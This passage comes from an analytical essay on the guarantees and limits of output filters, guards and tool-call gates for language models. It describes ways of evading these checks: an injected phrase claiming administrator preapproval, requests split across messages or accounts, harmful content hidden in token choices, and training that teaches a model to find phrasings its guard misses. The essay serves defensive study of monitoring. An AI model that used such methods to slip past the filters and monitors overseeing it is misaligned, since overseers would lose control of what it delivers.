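| Lookahead | Blocks an action if a violation could become unavoidable later | Judges the text so far, though some streaming guards predict how it will continue |
| Assured safe action | Every state in the winning region has one | A refusal that is safe in most contexts, without proof |
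| Minimum interference | Follows from the construction, relative to the model | An aim, which the operator checks by measuring false positives |
| Effect on learning | The agent usually learns with the shield in place, and often still converges | The model has usually finished training, and its response to further training is largely unknown |

For a large class of rules, a filter needs neither an environment model nor lookahead, although these look like its most serious gaps.

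### A case where the proof goes through

Let $h$ be the conversation so far, $y$ the model's draft and $B$ the set of pairs $(h, y)$ that the rule forbids. Suppose that the judge always decides correctly whether a pair is in $B$, that a fixed refusal $r$ is allowed after every possible conversation, and that the user receives nothing until the judge has decided. The filter delivers

$$
\text{output} =
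\begin{cases}
y & \text{if } (h,y) \notin B,\\
r & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

Every delivered answer then obeys the rule. If the user gets $y$, the judge has correctly found that the rule allows it. If the user gets $r$, the rule allows that too, by assumption. The filter also interferes as little as possible, because it replaces a draft only if the rule forbids it. The argument doesn't depend on the language model, so it holds even if an attacker has jailbroken the model completely.

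Computing the water tank's shield required searching backwards for states with no safe way to continue. An output filter can always safely refuse, so the same search finds no such states. The winning region therefore contains every state in which the rule has not yet been broken.

Such filters exist for narrow rules. Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, considers rules that a text breaks if it contains both of two patterns. The filter checks each chunk before releasing it and withholds the one that completes the pair. Suppose the patterns are the whole words "color" and "shape", and the model writes "colors color shape" one word at a time. The filter releases the first two words and withholds the third. The user has already seen "color", but that word alone is allowed.

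Frost proves that this filter makes the same decision at every chunk as one that rereads the whole text each time. Versions in two programming languages matched that reference on all of about 202,000 test cases. However, the filter applies its rule to the text so far. If the next character had been an "s", the finished answer would have contained "shapes" instead of "shape", and a full-output check would have passed it. Frost presents the result as evidence that the filter follows its patterns, not that the patterns capture harm.

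Exact checks can also be combined. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, points out that several monitors running in tandem enforce all of their rules. If one monitor edits the text, the others have to check the edited version.

### When refusing is itself unsafe

Suppose a chatbot is guiding a customer through replacing a gas hob, one step per message, and the operator forbids instructions for adjusting a gas regulator. The customer disconnects the old hose in step 1. Step 3 needs a regulator adjustment, so the filter blocks it and sends the standard apology. The apology contains nothing objectionable, but the customer now has a half-connected gas pipe and no instructions, whereas refusing before step 1 would have been safe.

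Here the filter needs lookahead after all. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car that has to slow down long before it reaches a cliff, and call planning ahead "the true power of synthesis". To plan ahead, the filter would need a model of what might happen in the conversation and in the customer's kitchen. Nobody can write such a model for conversations in general. For a fixed procedure, the operator can instead have the judge check the complete list of steps before the chatbot sends the first one.

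Another remedy is a better fallback. The message "Stop here, close the main gas valve and call a registered fitter" is safe at more points in the job than an apology is. ReGuard does something similar for driving, using a learned manoeuvre as the fallback instead of a stop.

### Harm spread over several messages

The proof allows the rule to depend on the whole conversation, but many filters check only the latest answer. Suppose a bot must never reveal a customer's full card number, and a user asks for the first four digits, then the next four, and so on. Each answer is acceptable on its own. To stop this, the filter needs memory but not lookahead. If it records which digits the bot has revealed, it can block the last group, and refusing is still safe because a refusal reveals no digits. In Schneider's standard example, a program may read files and send messages, but may not send a message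 after reading a file. A monitor can enforce this by recording whether the program has read a file.

Giving the filter a memory is harder when the user spreads the questions over several accounts, because the filter has to link them. When the harm depends on what the answers mean, the judge also has to detect that six innocent-looking answers together form a synthesis route.

Even with perfect memory, a filter can't enforce some rules, because they depend on what the model would have said in other circumstances. The internal chatbot described earlier denied that the Leeds and York offices would close but refused to discuss Hull. Employees learn something from this refusal unless the bot would also have refused if the Hull office were staying open. A filter that observes only the actual conversation can't check this. Schneider classifies such rules as policies on sets of possible runs, which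 no monitor of a single run can enforce exactly. He notes that, in practice, mechanisms against information leaks enforce a stricter rule that a monitor can check. For the chatbot, such a rule could be to refuse every question about office closures.

### Stopping text and holding it back

Once the user has received part of an answer, the filter can only stop the rest. Schneider worked out what a monitor can enforce if its only response is to halt the program. The monitor can't base its decisions on future steps, and the program may end at any moment, so every partial run that the monitor allows must already be acceptable. If the monitor rejects a run, it must do so after a finite number of steps. Such a monitor can therefore enforce only safety properties, which are properties that no continuation can restore once a run has violated them.

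Many sensible rules for text are not like that. Suppose that any answer giving a dose must also give the maximum for a day.

| Text so far | Does it obey the rule? | A filter that can only stop | A filter that can hold text back |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take two tablets every four hours." | No | Has to stop here or risk leaving the dose without its limit | Holds the sentence |
| The same, then "Never take more than eight in a day." | Yes | Reaches this point only if it took the risk | Releases both sentences |

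A filter that can only stop an answer will either block good answers or let some users get the dose alone, for instance when the model ends its answer after the dose.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) prove in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* that holding actions back removes this dilemma. They study edit automata, monitors that can suppress an action and insert it again later. Such a monitor holds actions back while the sequence so far breaks the rule and releases them as soon as the sequence obeys it. For programs that may run for ever, this works for a class of rules that includes every enforceable safety property and many others. A chatbot's answer always ends, and for runs that end, an edit automaton can enforce any rule that an algorithm can decide, provided the rule allows an empty output.

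The simplest such monitor for text is a full-output check. It lowers exposure compared with stopping mid-stream, and it can also enforce rules that stopping can't. The filter doesn't need to hold back everything. Under the dose rule, it could stream the introduction, hold back the text from the dose onward until the daily maximum appears, and then resume streaming. If the maximum never appeared, the user would receive only the introduction, which breaks no rule.

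Holding back doesn't work for actions that need a response from outside. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an email monitor, which can't pretend to send a message, wait to see what the program does with the reply, and then decide whether to send it. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies this to language-model agents. An edit automaton could enforce the rule that a confirmation eventually follows every payment by holding each payment until the confirmation arrives. A gate can't enforce this rule if it has to allow or block each payment when the agent proposes it. Ray also proves that letting the gate substitute another action doesn't allow it to enforce any additional rules, and Schneider likewise considered substitution "not materially different" from halting. A good fallback still makes a block less disruptive for the user.

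Deadlines are another exception, because a monitor can't stop time from passing. If anyone who mentions suicide must see a helpline number within ten seconds, holding the answer back only makes a violation more likely. The application has to show the number without waiting for the model.

### Replacing the proof with a measured risk

The exact argument doesn't hold if the judge sometimes errs, but an operator can still try to bound how often harm gets through. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) does this for a filter that works on one claim, roughly a sentence, at a time. If a guard flags the latest claim, the filter discards it and the chat model writes another. If this goes on too long, the filter randomly changes the model's stored computations so that the model writes something different.

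To get the bound, the operator runs the filtered model on $N$ calibration prompts. The guard gives each answer a probability of being unsafe, and $\hat R$ is the average. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of prompts, the true average is at most

$$\hat r = \min\left\{ h^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N};\, \hat R\right),\ \Phi_{\text{bin}}^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\delta}{e};\, N, \hat R\right) \right\},$$

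where

$$h(a,b) = a \ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

The function $h$ measures how surprising an observed average of $a$ would be if the true average were $b$. The first term in the minimum is the largest true average that would not make $\hat R$ too surprising. The second term is calculated the same way, but with the binomial distribution. The bound is the smaller of the two. If $\hat R$ and $\delta$ are both 5%, the bound is about 12% with 100 calibration prompts, 7% with 1,000 and 5.5% with 10,000.

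The inequalities in Kang and colleagues' proof concern average risk, although they word the theorem as if it covered the risk of each answer. A 7% bound would still hold if one answer in fifteen were certain to be harmful and the rest were harmless.

The experiments used two Llama 3.1 models and harmful requests from two public benchmarks, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, with added suffixes optimised to break each model's safety training. The filter had the lowest measured risk and the lowest bound of the six methods compared. Every setting selected with the theory to keep the risk below 10% did so when tested. With caching, the filter took less than 5 seconds per answer, whereas drawing ten answers and choosing the safest took more than 40. The paper does not state the number of calibration prompts, so a reader can't recompute the bounds.

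The more serious weakness is that "risk" here means the guard's score. In the earlier example of a filter that redraws until an answer passes, 31% of the delivered answers were unsafe, although the guard had passed every one. A bound computed from that guard's verdicts would put the risk close to zero. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends heavily on the guard's quality.

An operator can avoid this problem by having people label the delivered answers and using those labels instead of the guard's scores. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one answer in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to check about 30,000 answers and find no harmful ones.

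Another drawback of rewriting one claim at a time is that it doesn't always give the same mix of answers as drawing whole answers and discarding the flagged ones. Kang and colleagues state that the two mixes match as long as a flagged claim always makes the whole answer unacceptable, but they can differ even then. Suppose a model starts half its answers with opening A and half with opening B. The guard passes both openings and every continuation of A, but only 1% of the continuations of B. Discarding whole answers would leave opening B in about 1% of those delivered. Rewriting only the flagged claim leaves it in half of them, because the filter has already accepted the opening and redraws until some continuation passes. If the guard is fallible, many of the continuations of B that it passes may be unacceptable ones it failed to flag. A shield with lookahead would have taken into account what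 usually follows opening B.

### Why an adaptive adversary breaks the bound

The bound is guaranteed only if live requests resemble the calibration prompts, and an attacker has no reason to send requests that do. Even if the bound is 7%, someone may find a phrasing that gets past the filter 60% of the time, however many calibration prompts the operator used. Calibrating on known attacks, as Kang and colleagues did, covers attacks of the same kind but not new kinds.

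Ray's theory puts a price on this. Suppose an operator has calibrated a judge so that the chance of an unsafe action in a task of $H$ tool calls is at most $\delta$. An attacker can then alter the text that the judge reads, which raises its miss rate by at most $\eta$ per call. The guarantee weakens to

$$P(\text{unsafe}) \le \min\{1,\ \delta + H\eta\}.$$

In one test, Ray added a 16-token phrase about preapproval by an administrator to the judges' input. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges. With $\delta$ at 5% and $\eta$ at 20 points, the bound is 25% for a single call and gives no guarantee for a task of five calls.

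If the operator knew $\eta$, a stricter target of $\delta/H - \eta$ per call would restore the guarantee, but in this example that target is negative and so cannot be met. The operator also cannot learn $\eta$ by trying out attacks, because each successful attack gives only a lower bound on $\eta$.

A certificate can also be useless even when there is no attacker. When Ray calibrated 23 judges to miss at most 5% of violations, the resulting threshold made all of them block everything, probably because there was too little data. This method of calibration can't certify a miss rate below $1/(n+1)$ from $n$ violating examples, and Ray had only 35, half of which were used for calibration. With 17 or 18 examples, that limit is above 5%, so even a perfect judge would have had to block everything. At a target of 10%, the judge based on Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless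 items.

### Limits that better engineering cannot remove

For some rules, no exact judge can exist. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove that if a model could output any string, an exact guard would exist if and only if an algorithm could decide whether any given string breaks the rule.

No filter can block every program that would delete files when run and allow all others. Given any program $P$, one can write a second program that simulates $P$ without letting it touch any files, then deletes a file if $P$ finishes. The second program deletes a file exactly when $P$ finishes, so such a filter could tell whether any given program ever finishes. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this.

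The theorem sets no minimum for the average error rate, so a guard could be wrong about infinitely many strange programs and still be right about nearly all the programs people ask for. Real models also have a maximum output length, which makes the number of possible outputs finite. An exact guard could then exist in principle as a list, though an impractically long one. Most usefully, a monitor that watches the program run and can stop each deletion enforces the ban exactly. Amer and colleagues therefore favour controlling an agent's actions over judging in advance the text that requests them.

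An exact guard may exist but take too long to run. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models and some kinds of harm, no efficient filter works. Their proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which their maker can create quickly but anyone else can solve only through a long chain of calculations.

One such puzzle is to compute $r^{2^t}$ modulo $n$, where $n$ is the product of two secret primes. Starting from $r$, the solver squares and takes the remainder $t$ times. With $n = 7 \times 11 = 77$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$, ten squarings give 16. The maker knows the primes, so they can reduce the exponent modulo $(7-1)(11-1) = 60$. Since $2^{10} = 1024$ leaves a remainder of 4, the answer is $2^4 = 16$. With primes hundreds of digits long and a huge $t$, the solver may need years to find an answer that the maker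 can compute in a moment.

A language model draws its tokens at random, and those random choices can carry a hidden message. Ball and colleagues take any harmless model and construct a second one that hides a time-lock puzzle in its choices. They define harm by an "oracle", which represents what happens in the world and rates an output by the solution to its puzzle. By this definition the second model's outputs are harmful, but no efficient filter can tell them apart from the harmless model's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

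The theorem is hard to apply to a bomb recipe. Someone who can follow the recipe can understand it, so a filter with the same abilities could too. Ball and colleagues agree that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. They are concerned with outputs whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. The theorem shows that such harm can get past every efficient filter in a constructed case, but it doesn't show how often real models produce it.

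Their result about input filters is closer to practice. An attacker can hide a harmful request in a puzzle that the chat model has time to solve but a much faster filter does not. This is a reason to check the output as well, where the model's answer may be in plain language. (An attacker could ask for an encoded answer too.)

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model cannot achieve safety. That goes further than their theorems, which show only that such filters fail for some models and harms. The theorems also concern filters that lack full access to the model's internals, so they don't settle what a filter can do if it reads the model's activations, as Anthropic's probe does.

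Different rules for the same product can therefore have very different guarantees. Ray describes an assistant that must never email personal data to unapproved recipients, never transfer more than a set amount to anyone in a day, and never send anything after the user revokes access. A program with a memory can enforce the transfer limit and the revocation rule exactly. The rule about personal data depends on judging what a message means, so the operator can promise only a measured error rate. Amer and colleagues recommend writing such requirements as a tolerated error rate, under a stated pattern of use and against a stated adversary.

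### Training a model behind a filter

An agent that learns with a shield may be unsafe without it, as the water tank example showed. The same could happen to a language model, but only if it keeps learning while the filter is in place. Most operators add the filter after training is finished, so the model doesn't learn from having its outputs blocked.

The risk arises when a developer trains the model further on filtered conversations. If the model learns to imitate the delivered text, it will learn to refuse where the filter refused, including where the guard was wrong. Reinforcement learning can do worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a refusal earns a reward of 0.2 and a harmful answer that reaches the user earns 1, because the user is pleased with it. The guard misses 5% of harmful drafts and replaces the rest with a refusal. The expected reward for a harmful draft is

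$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0.2 = 0.24,$$

slightly more than the model gets for refusing by itself. Training then favours harmful drafts, and especially those that the guard tends to miss.

A penalty for blocked drafts helps only partly. If the reward after a block falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the harmful draft is worth 0.145 and the model earns more by refusing. But any phrasing the guard misses more than 11% of the time is still worth more than 0.2, so the penalty also teaches the model to look for them. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting the reward to the action the shield chose. For text, this would mean training the model on the refusal instead of its own draft, which removes the reward for blocked drafts but not for missed ones.

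Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains a language model behind an output filter and then removes the filter. The nearest evidence concerns behaviour during a single task, without any training. Ray ran an agent through 949 simulated tasks containing attacks, with and without a gate on its tool calls. A strict gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of calls and lowered task success from 25% to 18%. In a separate comparison of 389 matched tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 only with it. A lighter gate did much worse, with 29 attacks succeeding only without it and 22 only with it. Chance differences between runs may explain some of the attacks that succeeded only with a gate, but a refused agent evidently may try something else, and the new attempt can be more harmful.

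Tests on recorded answers can't show how a system will respond to being blocked. Ray constructs two systems that behave identically without a gate and have the same judge scores, but after a block, one stops and the other proposes a new violation. A developer who trains a model behind a filter can miss a similar problem by measuring only the violation rate in delivered answers, because that rate can stay low while the drafts get worse. The developer should also measure violations in the raw drafts before and after training, using reviewers or a guard that played no part in the training.
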